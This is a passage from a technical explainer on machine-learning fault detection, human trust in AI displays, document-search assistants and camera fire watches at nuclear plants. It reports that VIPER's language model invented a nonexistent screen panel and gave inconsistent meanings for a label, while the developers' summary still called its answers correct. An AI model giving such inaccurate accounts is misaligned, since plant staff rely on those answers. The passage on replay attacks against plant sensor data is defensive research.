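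In a companion study for the NRC, Godbole, Chen and colleagues (2025) had better signals for a similar problem. *Technical Considerations in the Application of Advanced Condition Monitoring for Inservice Testing* describes their simulation of a coolant pump in a pressurised-water reactor, with reactor coolant leaking into the pump's cooling water. Their 53 inputs included the flow of cooling water returning from each pump, which such a leak increases directly. For leaks of up to 5 US gallons (19 litres) a minute, their network's estimates were off by about 0.02 gallons a minute on average. They also simulated gradually growing leaks, three power levels and three stages of the reactor's fuel cycle.

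The two studies suggest that the choice of signals can matter more than the choice of network, although they are not a controlled comparison because they involve different reactors and different leaks. The range of faults used in training also matters. When Godbole and colleagues trained the network on leaks of up to 50 gallons a minute, it became less accurate on some small leaks because the large ones dominated the error that training minimises.

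### What a simulator can establish

A simulator gives exact fault times and can produce faults that no owner would allow on a real pump. It can also run the same hour with and without a fault, so any difference must come from the fault. It is especially good for finding faults that a tool would miss, because if seven signals don't reveal a leak in clean data, they are unlikely to reveal it among real noise.

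Success in a simulator is weaker evidence than success on real data, which are much messier. For *Characterizing Nuclear Cybersecurity States Using Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning* (2024), Chatzidakis, Theos and colleagues collected about 227 million readings from PUR-1, a small research reactor at Purdue University. About 110,000 of them were outliers, nearly all recorded while the reactor was operating. Some probably came from electromagnetic interference or from bubbles hitting a temperature sensor. Another 1.8 million readings were missing. One instrument produced a spike whenever it changed range, and operators differed in how they performed the same manoeuvre.

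Simulated sensors also don't age by themselves. This is a serious gap because, according to the NRC's *Public Meeting on Condition Monitoring* (2026), a summary of a meeting with industry, bad or unreliable instruments cause most of the alarms from software made by Curtiss-Wright.

The hardest limit to overcome is that a simulator contains only the faults its designers thought to model. The NRC team could discover that their detector missed the tube leak because the simulator included that fault, but they could not use it to test the detector on faults the designers had left out.

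### Questions for an inspector

Villarreal and colleagues do not offer a checklist, and their study sets no NRC policy. But their conclusions suggest several questions that an inspector could put to a plant that wants to use such a tool:

- Which faults can this equipment develop, and which signal responds to each one? Expert judgement picked the seven pump signals, and the team suggest that data analysis might choose better ones.
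- Which operating states do the training data cover? The pump detector knew only full power, but a reactor also goes through periods such as coastdown, when its power gradually falls before refuelling.
- How did the developer choose the alarm threshold? The team recommend comparing errors in normal operation with errors during realistic faults of different sizes.
- How fast did the test faults develop? Nobody knows how the pump classifier would respond to a seal that fails slowly.
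- Do live readings arrive at the same regular intervals as the training data? Irregular timing can cause false alarms or a wrong diagnosis.
- What happens when a sensor drops out? One idea for future research is to combine several models that each use only some of the signals.
- Has the tool worked on data from a real plant? Neither pump network had.

A poor answer to any of these could lead staff to repair a healthy pump or leave a faulty one running. How closely an inspector should examine the tool depends on what it is used for. Iyengar (2026), in *Public Meeting on Digital Condition Monitoring and Maintenance and Diagnostic (M&D) Centers*, lists four factors from a graded approach that the NRC explored in a February 2026 report: the risk class of the equipment; whether the tool describes, diagnoses or predicts; what would happen if it were wrong; and how well proven the technology is.

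### Why old data can look healthy

All of these questions are based on the assumption that the tool receives current readings. An intruder in a plant's data network might replace them with genuine readings from an earlier time, which is called a replay attack. Staff and software would then be relying on out-of-date information about the plant.

A detector that compares readings with predictions may miss a replay attack, in which old recorded signals replace live ones. It makes each prediction from recent readings, so if every signal comes from the same recording, the prediction and the reading both describe the same past moment. The residual, which is the difference between them, is then as small as it was when the recording was made. The noise and the relationships between signals also look right because they were real. Mo and Sinopoli proved in 2009 that, for a common type of detector based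 on a linear model of the plant, performance during a replay can approach performance with no attack.

One defence, called watermarking, adds small, known variations to the process. The detector can recognise an old recording because it lacks the current variations, but adding them makes control of the plant slightly less precise. Researchers at Purdue have looked for a method that only observes the process.

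In their first attempt, in the 2024 study for the NRC, the researchers trained three classifiers on examples of normal operation, falsified signals and a failed reactor shutdown. Each was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The first classifier separated normal from abnormal process data, the second checked for disruption of the computer network, and the third classified abnormal process data as either falsified or due to another cause. On events like those in training, the first missed 6 of 1,252 abnormal cases and raised no false alarms, and the other two made no mistakes.

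The results were much worse when the team falsified signals that had been genuine in the training examples. The first classifier missed 361 of 1,540 abnormal cases, or 23 per cent. The third labelled everything as falsified, including all 5,981 cases that were not. Its earlier perfect score was based on only one kind of non-falsified failure, so it had little chance to learn what other failures look like.

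The second classifier also failed at first. A computer's processor had been warmer when the team recorded normal data than when they recorded abnormal data, and the classifier had learned to use this temperature. When new abnormal data came from a warm processor, the classifier labelled all of it normal. Tests on data from the original sessions could not have revealed the problem. Chatzidakis and colleagues found it by examining the structure of the random forest, and the classifier made no errors after they corrected the temperature signal.

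### Separating falsified data from a real event

In *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework for Identification of Non-Stationary Concurrent False Data*, Dahm, Theos and colleagues (2025) trained a network only on data from normal operation at PUR-1, including start-ups, power changes and shutdowns. This later method therefore needs no examples of falsified data. The network used 30 seconds of data from eight signals to predict the neutron count, a measure of reactor power, five seconds ahead. The signals were the neutron count, its rate of change, and the position and direction of movement of three control rods, which absorb neutrons and so control the power.

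The method relies on some signals remaining genuine. If the neutron count falls as though the reactor were shutting down while the rods stay still, the prediction and the reading disagree. The software averages the residual over the last 5 seconds and the last 60 seconds, with the neutron count scaled from 0 to 1, and flags an anomaly when

average over 5 s > 0.07, or average over 60 s > 0.04

The short average catches sudden disagreements quickly, and the long one catches smaller disagreements that last.

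A large residual does not reveal its cause, so the next step estimates how much each signal contributed to it. The team adapted SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, which come from the theory of how to divide a shared gain fairly among several players. For signal *j* the value is

*φ*ⱼ = Σ_S [ |*S*|! (*p* − |*S*| − 1)! / *p*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *p* is the number of signals and *S* is any set of signals that leaves out *j*. *v*(*S*) is the prediction error, relative to the average error, when the signals in *S* move as recorded and the others stay at a baseline. The formula averages the change in error when signal *j* also moves as recorded. Standard SHAP often uses the long-term average as its baseline, but a reactor seldom runs at its average power, so Dahm and colleagues used the state at the start of each 30-second window.

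When several falsified signals come from the same old shutdown, they are consistent with the false neutron count. Including them reduces the error, so their values are negative, while the genuine signals have values near zero. This pattern helps staff identify the false signals. The paper illustrates the pattern with averages but gives no error rate for this step.

Finally, the software applies three physical rules. A rod's position should change only in the direction the rod is reported to move. The measured rate of change should match the change in the neutron count. The rate should not vary widely if no rod has moved for ten seconds. If a rule fails for two seconds in a row, the software classifies the event as falsified data.

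The researchers tested the method on real emergency shutdowns and fast power changes, and on records altered to show a shutdown while the reactor stayed at power. The last three columns give the share of flagged points that broke each rule.

| Data | Seconds classified correctly | Rod position against movement | Neutron count against rate | Rate against rod movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 99.2% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0% |
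| Fast power changes | 99.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Real emergency shutdowns | 99.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One signal falsified | 93.5% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Two signals falsified | 93.4% | 0% | 0% | 24.5% |
| Five signals falsified | 93.5% | 94.0% | 0% | 24.5% |

The method detected every false shutdown once the falsified power began to drop. It missed about 19 per cent of the seconds of falsified data, mostly at the start, when the old readings happened to match the reactor's true state. In normal operation it raised false alarms in 0.8 per cent of seconds, or about half a minute in every hour. This is promising for a small research reactor, but a power plant with many such detectors would need a much lower rate.

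The rules separated falsified data from genuine shutdowns and power changes very well, but it is much less clear whether they can separate it from broken equipment. Dahm and colleagues argue that two consecutive violations cannot come from a malfunction, but they tested no equipment faults and left sensor drift for future work. A position sensor that sticks while its rod moves would violate the first rule even with no intruder.

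Contradictions like this occur in ordinary operation. In slides presented at the same meeting as Iyengar's, Austin Crook and Scott Nedrow of Curtiss-Wright described a plant where a bearing's oil temperature rose by about 20°F (11°C). The control system indicated that the oil pump was running, but the pump had tripped without an alarm. Plant staff discovered this when they checked the pump itself, and the oil cooled after they started a second one. A rule that treated every contradiction between signals as falsification would have wrongly attributed this fault to an intruder.

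## Predicting cooling-water faults, and what staff do with the prediction

Staff sometimes have to check a reading against the equipment itself, as they did with the tripped oil pump. Idaho National Laboratory has studied how people combine a tool's output with their own checks, mostly in the circulating water system, which carries waste heat away from the steam that has passed through the turbine.

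### Why plants start with the cooling water

Steam leaving the turbine flows into a condenser, where cold water running through tubes turns it back into liquid. The circulating water system pumps in this cold water, usually from a river, a lake, the sea or a cooling tower. If the flow drops, the steam condenses at a higher temperature and pressure and the turbine gets less energy out of it, so the first effect of a fault is lower electricity output. The circulating pumps are usually not safety-related because other systems can remove the reactor's decay heat after a shutdown, but losing the pumps can force a shutdown in which those systems are needed.

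The Salem plant in New Jersey draws its water directly from the Delaware River, and each of its two units has six circulating pumps behind racks and moving screens. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Technology for Predictive Maintenance* (Walker, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) reports that losing some of these pumps makes the plant reduce power, and losing more than half forces a shutdown. The most common problem is waterbox fouling, in which grass and debris collect in the chambers that feed the condenser tubes.

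PKMJ Technical Services' *Integrated Risk-Informed Condition Based Maintenance Capability and Automated Platform* presents the cooling-water system as a good pilot because it isn't safety-related, it affects power output, and methods developed for it can be used elsewhere in the plant. According to POWER Magazine, many plants cannot remotely monitor the water level or the moving screens at their intakes and instead monitor condenser pressure, which changes only after the flow has dropped.

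Fouling appeals to developers mainly because it happens often, unlike the fan failures at Cooper. Salem's hourly records from 2009 to 2020 gave the Idaho team about 46,000 examples of fouling and 174,000 of healthy operation. The team used work orders to date the faults, so the labels are approximate. Rarer faults remain a problem, with only 502 examples of damage to a pump's diffuser, the part that slows the water as it leaves the pump.

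Walker and colleagues trained six kinds of model to recognise fouling and tested them on pumps the models had not seen, which is a harder test than randomly splitting the hours from all pumps between training and testing. With equal numbers of healthy and fouled hours in training, a neural network had a median recall (the share of fouled hours it identified) of 97 per cent and a simple decision tree 98 per cent. With five healthy hours for every fouled one, the neural network's recall fell to 82 per cent and the decision tree's to zero, because the tree labelled almost everything healthy.

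The report gives fewer false alarms as a reason for choosing recall, but recall doesn't measure false alarms. A model that labelled every hour as fouled would have 100 per cent recall. The results therefore don't show how often the models' false alarms would lead staff to open a clean waterbox.

### Adding the maintenance record in Ontario

Ontario Power Generation, a Canadian plant operator, worked with the Idaho laboratory on a different problem. A sensor can show that something changed, but the reason is often in a shift log or work order. *Condition-Based Maintenance of a Circulating Water System* (Godbole, Wang and colleagues, 2024) combined sensor data with these written records for a plant with several heavy-water reactors. It used four anonymised signals from the cooling-water system and one environmental variable.

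The team first removed seasonal variation from each signal. They used a linear model to estimate the signal from the environmental variable, then subtracted the estimate to get a residual. They fitted the model with a Huber loss, which squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, so that a few weeks of outage would not badly skew the fit.

The team then used the DBSCAN algorithm to find anomalies. It classes a reading as part of a cluster if at least 2,000 readings lie within a set distance of it, or if it is within that distance of another reading that meets this test. It classes all other readings as anomalies. The team chose both the distance and the 2,000-reading threshold by hand, and the same settings worked on different stretches of data, with and without seasonal variation.

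This rule can be a problem for lasting faults because, if a fault holds the signals at a new steady level for long enough, the faulty readings become one another's neighbours and form their own cluster. At one reading a minute, 2,000 readings would take about 33 hours.

The text software searched the logs for equipment names and words about the equipment's condition, for example in a note that a component was shut down for maintenance. A statistical test then compared the readings around each event with normal readings. If the readings looked normal before the event and abnormal after it, the software marked the event as a possible cause.

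Godbole and colleagues reported that DBSCAN captured all the anomalies, judging by the plots and the plant's written records. Many were outages or planned maintenance, which staff already knew about. Matching those to the logs could clear a large share of the alerts that would otherwise need an engineer. But Godbole and colleagues give no miss rate, false-alarm rate or warning time, and they leave a model that predicts faults to future work. They plan to train that model on DBSCAN's labels, so it would learn DBSCAN's mistakes too. Mandelli's (2024) slides on the wider project list automating the decision process among the aims, and a plant would need the miss and false-alarm rates to do that.

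### Watching the water before it arrives at Ascó

The models at Salem can detect fouling only after it has changed a temperature or a motor current. At the Ascó plant in Spain, the operator ANAV and the services company GDES point cameras at the intake channel to find floating vegetation before it reaches the cooling system. The system, called iAlgae, combines ordinary and thermal cameras with multispectral ones, which record several separate bands of light, and alerts crews, who remove the vegetation. World Nuclear News' *Algae early-warning system aims to offer safety, operational benefits* (2026) reports the developers' results.

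In 144 days of testing at the plant, iAlgae processed more than a million images and detected 710 mats of algae. Some covered less than a square metre, and many were hard to see by eye. The developers say performance stayed stable in rain, fog, wind, turbulent water and changing light.

The 710 detections were made in real conditions, but they show little about the system's accuracy without knowing how many mats the cameras missed and how many alerts were actually foam or shadow. The system found about five mats a day in roughly 7,000 daily images. If it wrongly flagged one image in 1,000, it would raise about seven false alerts a day, more than the number of mats it found. The developers also don't say how long before the mats arrived the alerts came, or whether any alert prevented a loss of power.

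### What the engineer sees

At Salem, engineers see the prediction in a program called VIPER. Its main screen shows the diagnosis, such as "healthy" or "waterbox fouling", with the model's confidence. Around the diagnosis, it shows the current readings, a 24-hour forecast for a chosen signal, a plot for comparing signals, and a curve showing where today's value falls among past ones. VIPER does not estimate how long a pump has left before it fails.

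Another panel shows a score for how much each reading contributed to the diagnosis. VIPER can calculate these scores in two ways. In one example, the rise in water temperature across the condenser contributed most to a diagnosis of fouling, because it was above 14.59°F (8.1°C).

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, builds a simple copy of the model that holds only near the current readings. The software makes many altered versions of the readings, runs each through the real model, and fits a weighted sum to the answers by minimising

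Σ *w*(*z*) [ *f*(*z*) − *b*₀ − Σⱼ *b*ⱼ*z*ⱼ ]²

The outer sum runs over the altered versions. *f*(*z*) is the real model's probability of fouling for version *z*, and the weight *w*(*z*) is larger for versions closer to the actual readings. *z*ⱼ is 1 if reading *j* stays in its current range and 0 if it does not. The fitted number *b*ⱼ is the score shown on the screen for reading *j*.

The other method is SHAP, which the Purdue researchers adapted to find falsified signals. Here it divides the change in predicted probability among the model's inputs. Suppose the model predicts a 20 per cent chance of fouling without the temperature rise or the motor current, 70 per cent with only the temperature rise, 30 per cent with only the current, and 90 per cent with both. The temperature rise adds 50 points if it is included first and 60 if it is included second, so its score is the average, 55. The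 current adds 10 or 20 points, so its score is 15. The two scores add up to the full increase of 70 points.

Both methods explain the model's behaviour, which an engineer can easily mistake for an explanation of the pump's behaviour. Walker, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstration and Evaluation of Explainable and Trustworthy Predictive Technology for Condition-based Maintenance*, compared three models on four past cases. In one case of real fouling, a neural network was right and the other two models were wrong, yet all three ranked the temperature rise as the most important reading, so a plausible explanation did not distinguish the right answer from the wrong ones. In another case, the neural network correctly diagnosed a damaged diffuser even though the reading it scored highest counted against that diagnosis.

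The confidence figure can also mislead. In 2023 the team trained models to predict a motor's temperature from data in which the water warmed by no more than 15°F, then tested them on 972 hotter cases. A random forest's 95 per cent intervals should have contained the true temperature 95 per cent of the time, but they did so in 43 per cent of the cases nearest the training data and 4 per cent of those farthest away. VIPER therefore warns when readings lie outside the training data. But it classed all four cases from 2024 as outside, including the easy ones, so the warning did not help distinguish easy cases from hard ones.

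### What the user studies found

Agarwal, Walker and colleagues tested an early version of the display on a maintenance decision (*Technical Basis for Advanced Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Adoption*, 2022). Participants treated the model as one more piece of evidence and were more willing to trust it once they could check other information on the screen. A year later the team demonstrated a simplified version at a conference and surveyed 32 people.

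| Statement | Disagreed | Neutral | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The display gives enough information to trust the recommendation | 0 | 5 | 27 |
| The explanation panel makes me comfortable with the recommendation | 0 | 4 | 28 |
| I would make decisions without fully understanding the algorithm | 9 | 12 | 11 |
| I would trust the model over my own conclusion | 9 | 16 | 7 |

The Idaho team took this as evidence that explanations build trust. The respondents probably included few or none of the maintenance engineers the program is for, and they were rating a demonstration. A display that was equally convincing when the model was wrong would get the same scores. A plant needs trust to rise and fall with the tool's accuracy, which an opinion survey can't measure.

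In 2024 the team took VIPER to an event at the plant owner's training centre. Staff watched for two to five minutes and answered up to four questions. Of the 22 who commented on unnecessary information, 17 said there was none. Two people asked for an estimate of the time to failure and two for flashing alarms. Three said, in effect, that AI was coming to replace them.

A longer study followed, in which seven people with some experience of nuclear maintenance directed a researcher who operated the program. Most found the layout clear, but a set of check boxes confused them, and two said the combined diagnosis did not stand out from those of the individual models. When asked for the current diagnosis, one of the seven got it wrong. Seven people are too few to estimate how often this would happen, but the mistake suggests that staff can misread a correct prediction.

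The 2024 version also has a language model that answers questions about the screen. When asked to describe the screen's seven areas, it listed seven but left out a real one and included an "Additional Information Panel" that does not exist. It also expanded DT, the label for the temperature rise, as "Decision Tree" in one answer and "Digital Thermometer" in another. The report's summary nevertheless states that the model interpreted every area correctly. VIPER colours each sentence of an answer by how well reference documents support it, but the automatic check that determines the colours agreed with human judges only about 70 per cent of the time.

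### Too much trust, too little, and lost skill

A good tool can weaken the check that is supposed to catch its errors. Suppose a model misses 3 per cent of fouled hours and an engineer who studies the same hours independently would miss 10 per cent. Together they miss 0.3 per cent. If the engineer comes to trust the model and studies only half the hours, the figure rises to

0.03 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.10) = 0.0165

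or about 1.7 per cent, more than five times as many. The pair still does much better than the engineer did alone, so nobody at the plant has an obvious reason to notice the decline.

Research on people and automation supports the worry. Walker and colleagues cite earlier studies in which attention fell after about ten minutes of passive monitoring, a problem that also affects people on fire watch. They also cite evidence that experts lose their skill at a task when they stop performing it and only supervise. When sensors replace an inspection round, the plant loses whatever else the inspector would have seen, such as a leaking pipe on a system the model doesn't monitor.

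The opposite failure, ignoring the tool, is most likely when false alarms are common, as in the monitoring centres with long backlogs. The flashing alarm that two staff members asked for would help only if false alarms were rare.

It is harder to predict which failure a given plant will have. Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthiness and Trust*, reviewed 41 papers and found that a system's performance and reliability, and users' expertise and understanding of it, predict how much they trust it. In some experiments, higher risk made people rely on automation more than on human teammates, and in others it made them use the automation less. In one experiment, people facing higher risk were more accurate but spent longer checking. They found no work on how the particular risks of a nuclear plant affect trust in language models.

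### Keeping the human check real

Neither the 2023 nor the 2024 user study measured what staff do when the tool is wrong, so the evidence for any remedy is indirect.

The most natural check for nuclear staff is an independent indication, since their safety culture already discourages relying on a single source. VIPER puts the raw readings beside the diagnosis for this reason. But those readings are also the model's inputs, so a faulty sensor would mislead both the model and the engineer. Voting among three models has the same limit. It gave the right answer in three of the four test cases, while the neural network alone was right in all four. A fourth model, trained only on healthy data, missed every instance of the diffuser fault. Salem has a better check for fouling, which raises the pump's inlet pressure. Staff measured that pressure by hand because no online sensor recorded it. A plant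 that cut this round to save labour would lose the one reading that doesn't depend on the model's sensors.

One employee at the 2024 event suggested that users should make their own diagnosis before seeing the program's. This keeps their diagnostic skills in use and produces a record of whether they agree with the program, but it takes up most of the time the tool was meant to save. A plant could do this for only a sample of cases.

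The team's proposed experiment would have participants make 12 maintenance decisions, some with the model's recommendation and some without. It would mainly measure their confidence, along with their speed and accuracy. Confidence would be a poor measure of success because a wrong recommendation can also raise it. The most informative cases would be those where the model is wrong.

If staff recorded why they dismissed an alarm, the plant could check the reason when a crew later opened the waterbox, and developers would get the labels they lack. The 2024 survey covered part of this when it asked staff how the screen should show that someone had taken or delayed a maintenance action. Staff would need to give their evidence, for example "inlet pressure normal at 14:00". A menu with "false alarm" at the top would soon fill the record with that answer, and a model trained on it would learn to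 ignore real faults.

A supervisor could measure directly whether staff still notice faults by slipping known ones, called seeded faults, into the data. VIPER can already load past cases from a menu. Monthly tests would give only 12 results a year, so even if staff caught every fault, their true miss rate could still be as high as 22 per cent, by the same reasoning as for a detector's test set. Someone might also stop a healthy pump during a test or mistake a real fault for a drill, so the supervisor would have to reveal the test before anyone touched equipment and keep the live readings visible throughout.

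Finally, the tool will sometimes be down. VIPER's designers expect an engineer who doubts a diagnosis to analyse the trends independently, but the trend plots are in the same program. A fallback needs readings from another source, a written procedure and staff who have used that procedure recently. Switching the tool off for a few days would test whether the plant has all three, and the risk is fairly low on a system that isn't safety-related. The program must also clearly show when it has failed, since staff could mistake a frozen "healthy" screen for a current reading.

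### Assistants that search documents

The AI product most widely available to US plants in 2026 retrieves information rather than predicting faults. Atomic Canyon launched NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, in August for plants that belong to industry bodies such as the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) describes two parts. One answers questions using regulations, standards and technical reports, and the other finds relevant past events at other plants. Early users in a six-month pilot included Constellation Energy, which operates 21 reactors.

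Atomic Canyon describes NIVA as a way to find and apply knowledge, and a Constellation executive spoke of helping employees use the industry's expertise. By these accounts, staff still make the operating decisions. NIVA receives no live pump data and responds only when asked, so it doesn't add to the alarm load. Users can check an answer by reading its source document, which is easier than checking a fault diagnosis before anyone has opened the waterbox.

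Its omissions are still hard to notice. An engineer who asks about past diffuser failures and gets four reports sees no sign that a fifth exists. The launch announcement gives no figures for missed documents or wrong answers. Methods for producing such figures are still developing. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)* (Boring, Spielman and colleagues, 2026) proposed a structured way to evaluate language models for nuclear use only a month before NIVA's launch.

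Search tools may also start to diagnose faults. Atomic Canyon planned to pilot a troubleshooting assistant before the end of 2026, and it sells a related product that connects to a plant's own procedures and maintenance history. An engineer who asks such a system why a pump is running hot will get a probable cause, and will need a way to check it that doesn't depend on the assistant.

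## Replacing a human fire watch with a camera, from 1992 to mobile carts

An engineer who doubts a cooling-water tool can still inspect the pump, but a camera used as a fire watch replaces the person who would have gone to look. In 1992, the owner of one US plant asked to use a camera this way, without recognition software.

### What a fire watch does

Apart from hot work, plants usually post a fire watch because of an impairment, meaning that some part of the fire protection cannot work as intended. Examples include a blocked sprinkler head, a cracked fire barrier and a fire door propped open to let a cable through.

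A human fire watch does much more than spot flames, according to *Compensatory and Alternative Regulatory Measures for Nuclear Power Plant Fire Protection (CARMEN-FIRE)*, a 2015 reference report that Brookhaven National Laboratory prepared for the NRC. The watch looks for stray combustible material and possible ignition sources, recognises early signs of fire by sight or smell, tells the control room where the fire is and what is burning, and keeps a log. Some plants also train their watches to start fighting a fire. During hot work, the watch can stop the job if it becomes unsafe.

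In October 2009, NRC inspectors saw a grinder throwing sparks four to five feet (up to 1.5 metres) with nobody on fire watch. The plant had stopped requiring a fire watch for that type of grinding in 2003. The inspectors objected partly because a person on watch could have closed doors to contain a fire, which detection alone would not do.

A watch for an impairment usually takes one of three forms. A fire area is a part of the plant enclosed by fire-resistant barriers.

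| Form | What the person does | Where plants use it |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Stays in one fire area at all times | Usually where no automatic fire detection is working |
| Hourly | Visits each area 24 times in 24 hours, with an occasional margin of 15 minutes | Usually where automatic detection still works |
| Once per shift | Tours the areas every eight hours | Special cases, such as inside the reactor containment |

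Plants and the NRC have disagreed about what "continuous" means. One plant defined it as a visit every 15 minutes and let one person patrol several fire areas, but NRC staff rejected this in 1998. One person may patrol several rooms about every 15 minutes, but only if all the rooms are in the same fire area and nobody is welding, grinding or burning there.

### How Browns Ferry shaped the rules

The modern rules grew out of a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama on 22 March 1975. It began when someone used a lit candle to check for air leaking through a temporary foam seal around cables. The fire damaged about 1,600 cables, many of which served equipment needed to shut the reactor down safely.

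Until then the NRC had set only broad objectives for fire protection. A plant could generally meet them by following local fire codes and getting an acceptable rating from its insurer, so nuclear plants had much the same protection as fossil-fuelled ones. Today's compensatory measures began with a review group appointed after the fire, which recommended that plants provide temporary protection whenever they disabled a fire-protection system.

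In 1976 and 1977 the NRC asked operating plants to add fire protection to their technical specifications. Under the standard version, a plant that discovered an impairment had one hour to put a compensatory measure in place. Some owners refused to adopt parts of the new guidance, so in 1980 the agency issued binding rules, which included fire-resistance ratings for the barriers around vital cables.

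From 1986 the NRC let plants move most of these requirements out of the technical specifications and into documents that the plants control. This later made it much easier to use cameras. A plant still needs NRC approval to change a watch that its technical specifications require. Otherwise it can usually substitute another measure after its own evaluation, provided the change would not harm its ability to shut down safely after a fire.

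Fire watches are supposed to be temporary. The NRC expects a plant to repair an impairment at the first opportunity, typically within 18 months, but some watches have lasted for years. At one plant, hourly patrols that began in 1997 because of thin fireproofing on steel beams continued in 2004. The plant blamed the delay on high radiation in the three remaining areas.

Many plants also relied on patrols while they dealt with Thermo-Lag, a barrier material that performed worse in fires than it was rated to. In 1996 the NRC decided that these patrols were acceptable and set no time limit on them. Campaigners at the Nuclear Information and Resource Service (NIRS) argued that hourly patrols did not make up for the defective barriers.

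### The delay a camera has to beat

A fire that starts at a random moment between two hourly patrols waits 30 minutes on average for someone to arrive. If patrols are unevenly spaced, the wait is longer, because a fire is more likely to start during a long gap than a short one. For gaps of length *T*, the average wait is

E[*T*²] / (2 E[*T*])

where E means the average. Gaps that alternate between 45 and 75 minutes still average an hour, but the average wait rises to about 32 minutes.

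This delay comes from the patrol alone. Hourly patrols generally cover areas with working detectors, which may raise the alarm sooner, so thirty minutes is a fair baseline for fires that the detectors miss or have not yet sensed.

A camera watches all the time, so its average delay depends mostly on the fires it misses. Suppose it reports a fire within one minute but misses a share *m* of fires, and each missed fire waits for an operator who tours the area every eight hours. That operator takes 240 minutes to arrive on average, so the average delay in minutes is

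(1 − *m*) × 1 + *m* × 240

With a miss rate of 5 per cent, the average delay is about 13 minutes, and the camera's average is shorter than the patrol's as long as it misses fewer than about 12 per cent of fires. However, a patrol that keeps to its schedule reaches every fire within about an hour, while this camera would leave one fire in 20 burning for up to eight hours. A plant that compared only the averages could therefore accept a camera that made its worst fires much more severe.

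Early detection also has little value if nobody can respond in time. In one hypothetical case in the NRC report, a cable with a cracked barrier around it runs directly above electrical equipment that could catch fire. The fire would damage the cable in five to eight minutes, but the fire brigade takes ten minutes to arrive. An hourly patrol would have an 8 to 13 per cent chance of passing in that time, and even an instant camera alarm would not get the brigade there soon enough. The suggested remedies include either wrapping the damaged section in a ceramic-fibre blanket or using a detector that senses overheating material before it burns. Operators would also need instructions for protecting the pump that depends on the cable.

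In 1996, inspectors found that the Palisades plant in Michigan relied too heavily on patrols. Several design faults would have made it harder to shut the plant down safely after a fire, and hourly patrols were the only compensatory measure. The NRC proposed a $50,000 penalty. A camera would have been no better than the patrols, because the operators needed a plan for working around fire damage.

### The FitzPatrick camera

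In January 1992 the FitzPatrick plant in New York State had a failed penetration seal. These seals fill the gaps where items such as cables and pipes pass through a fire barrier. Neither side of the barrier had a working fire detector, so the technical specifications required a continuous fire watch. The seal was in a locked high-radiation room where dose rates reached about 1 millisievert an hour.

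In *Use of a Closed Circuit Monitoring System* (1992), the New York Power Authority, which owned the plant, estimated that people on watch in a quieter part of the room would together receive about 0.15 millisieverts a day. The plant's other fire watches together accounted for an estimated 0.20 millisieverts a day, so this one would increase the total by 75 per cent. Just outside the room, the dose would be about 0.04 millisieverts a day.

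The owner therefore moved the watcher outside and provided a screen. It showed the seal and the surrounding area through a camera inside, which the watcher could turn, tilt and zoom. Two battery-powered smoke detectors inside partly made up for the watcher's inability to smell smoke from outside. An intercom locked on transmit let the watcher hear their alarms.

The radiation was also a problem for the smoke detectors. They were ionisation detectors, which contain a small radioactive source and sense smoke when particles block its radiation. Radiation from the room might make up for what the smoke blocked, so a detector could miss the smoke. The manufacturer had no data on this. The owner proposed switching to photoelectric detectors, which sense smoke with light, and the NRC agreed.

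The owner tested the system once a week. By the same arithmetic as for patrols, a fault that starts at a random time and goes unnoticed will last three and a half days on average before the next test. The watcher would quickly notice a lost picture, but probably not a smoke detector that had become less sensitive.

The agency gave its answer on 2 April in a letter, NRC's *Use of a Closed Circuit Monitoring System* (1992). It accepted the camera, together with the added detection, until the plant repaired the seal. But the owner had also asked to use the method elsewhere, for seals that would take more than a day to repair in places with high radiation or other dangers to health. The NRC refused to give general approval and said it would decide case by case, weighing factors such as:

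- the fire protection, detection and suppression available in the area
- the specifications of the camera system
- the amount of combustible material
- how far the camera would reduce workers' radiation doses.

The list includes no maximum detection time or miss rate, so another plant could not have known in advance whether its camera would pass. FitzPatrick was also a fairly easy case because the owner reported no significant quantity of combustible material near the seal, the camera had to cover only one known place, and the benefit to workers was clear. Above all, a person still watched the screen, so the decision only weakly supports relying on software to recognise a fire.

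### Patrols that existed only on paper

At the Farley plant in Alabama, four contract workers deliberately skipped fire-watch rounds between September and December 2011 and recorded them as done. The NRC's *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Reactor Licensees* lists a notice of violation in March 2013 but no fine.

At Waterford in Louisiana, seven people skipped hourly rounds and falsified their logs. The NRC also found that a supervisor had deliberately failed to identify and correct the problem. The case ended in April 2016 with an order that formalised commitments the owner, Entergy, had made in mediation.

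Entergy also owned the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts, where one worker missed fire checks and falsified the reports between June 2012 and June 2014. The NRC could have fined the company $70,000 but did not, according to a local news report reposted in Beyond Nuclear's *Entergy avoids fine in falsified fire report case at Pilgrim Station* (2016). Falsified patrol logs at a Tennessee Valley Authority plant led to a $140,000 penalty.

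Skipped rounds lengthen the wait more than one might expect. If a worker skips a share *q* of hourly rounds at random, the average wait in minutes becomes

30 × (1 + *q*) / (1 − *q*)

With hourly rounds, the average time between a fire starting and the next round is 30 minutes. Skipping one round in ten at random raises that average to about 37 minutes, and skipping half raises it to 90. A plant that compares a camera with an hourly patrol that never misses a round may therefore be holding the camera to a higher standard than its own staff meet.

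However, four cases cannot show how often workers skip visits and falsify logs. Each stop on an hourly patrol needs 8,760 visits a year, and nobody has published what share of visits workers skip across the industry. Other cases may also have gone undetected. The known cases prove that false logs can go unnoticed for months or years, so a plant cannot treat a complete log as proof that workers made every visit.

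The cases don't show that a camera would detect fires better than a person. If the only problem is missed rounds, a plant could keep the human patrol and have the worker scan an electronic tag at each stop. A camera also needs people to test it. Someone willing to falsify a patrol record could falsify a weekly camera test, and one false entry would then cover a week instead of an hour.

Automatic detectors can also have hidden faults. In 2001 the NRC cited Palisades for improperly locating and installing smoke detectors in the cable spreading room, where many of a plant's cables come together. Unlike a skipped patrol, an error like this can affect detection continuously until someone finds it.

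### From watching a screen to detecting fire with software

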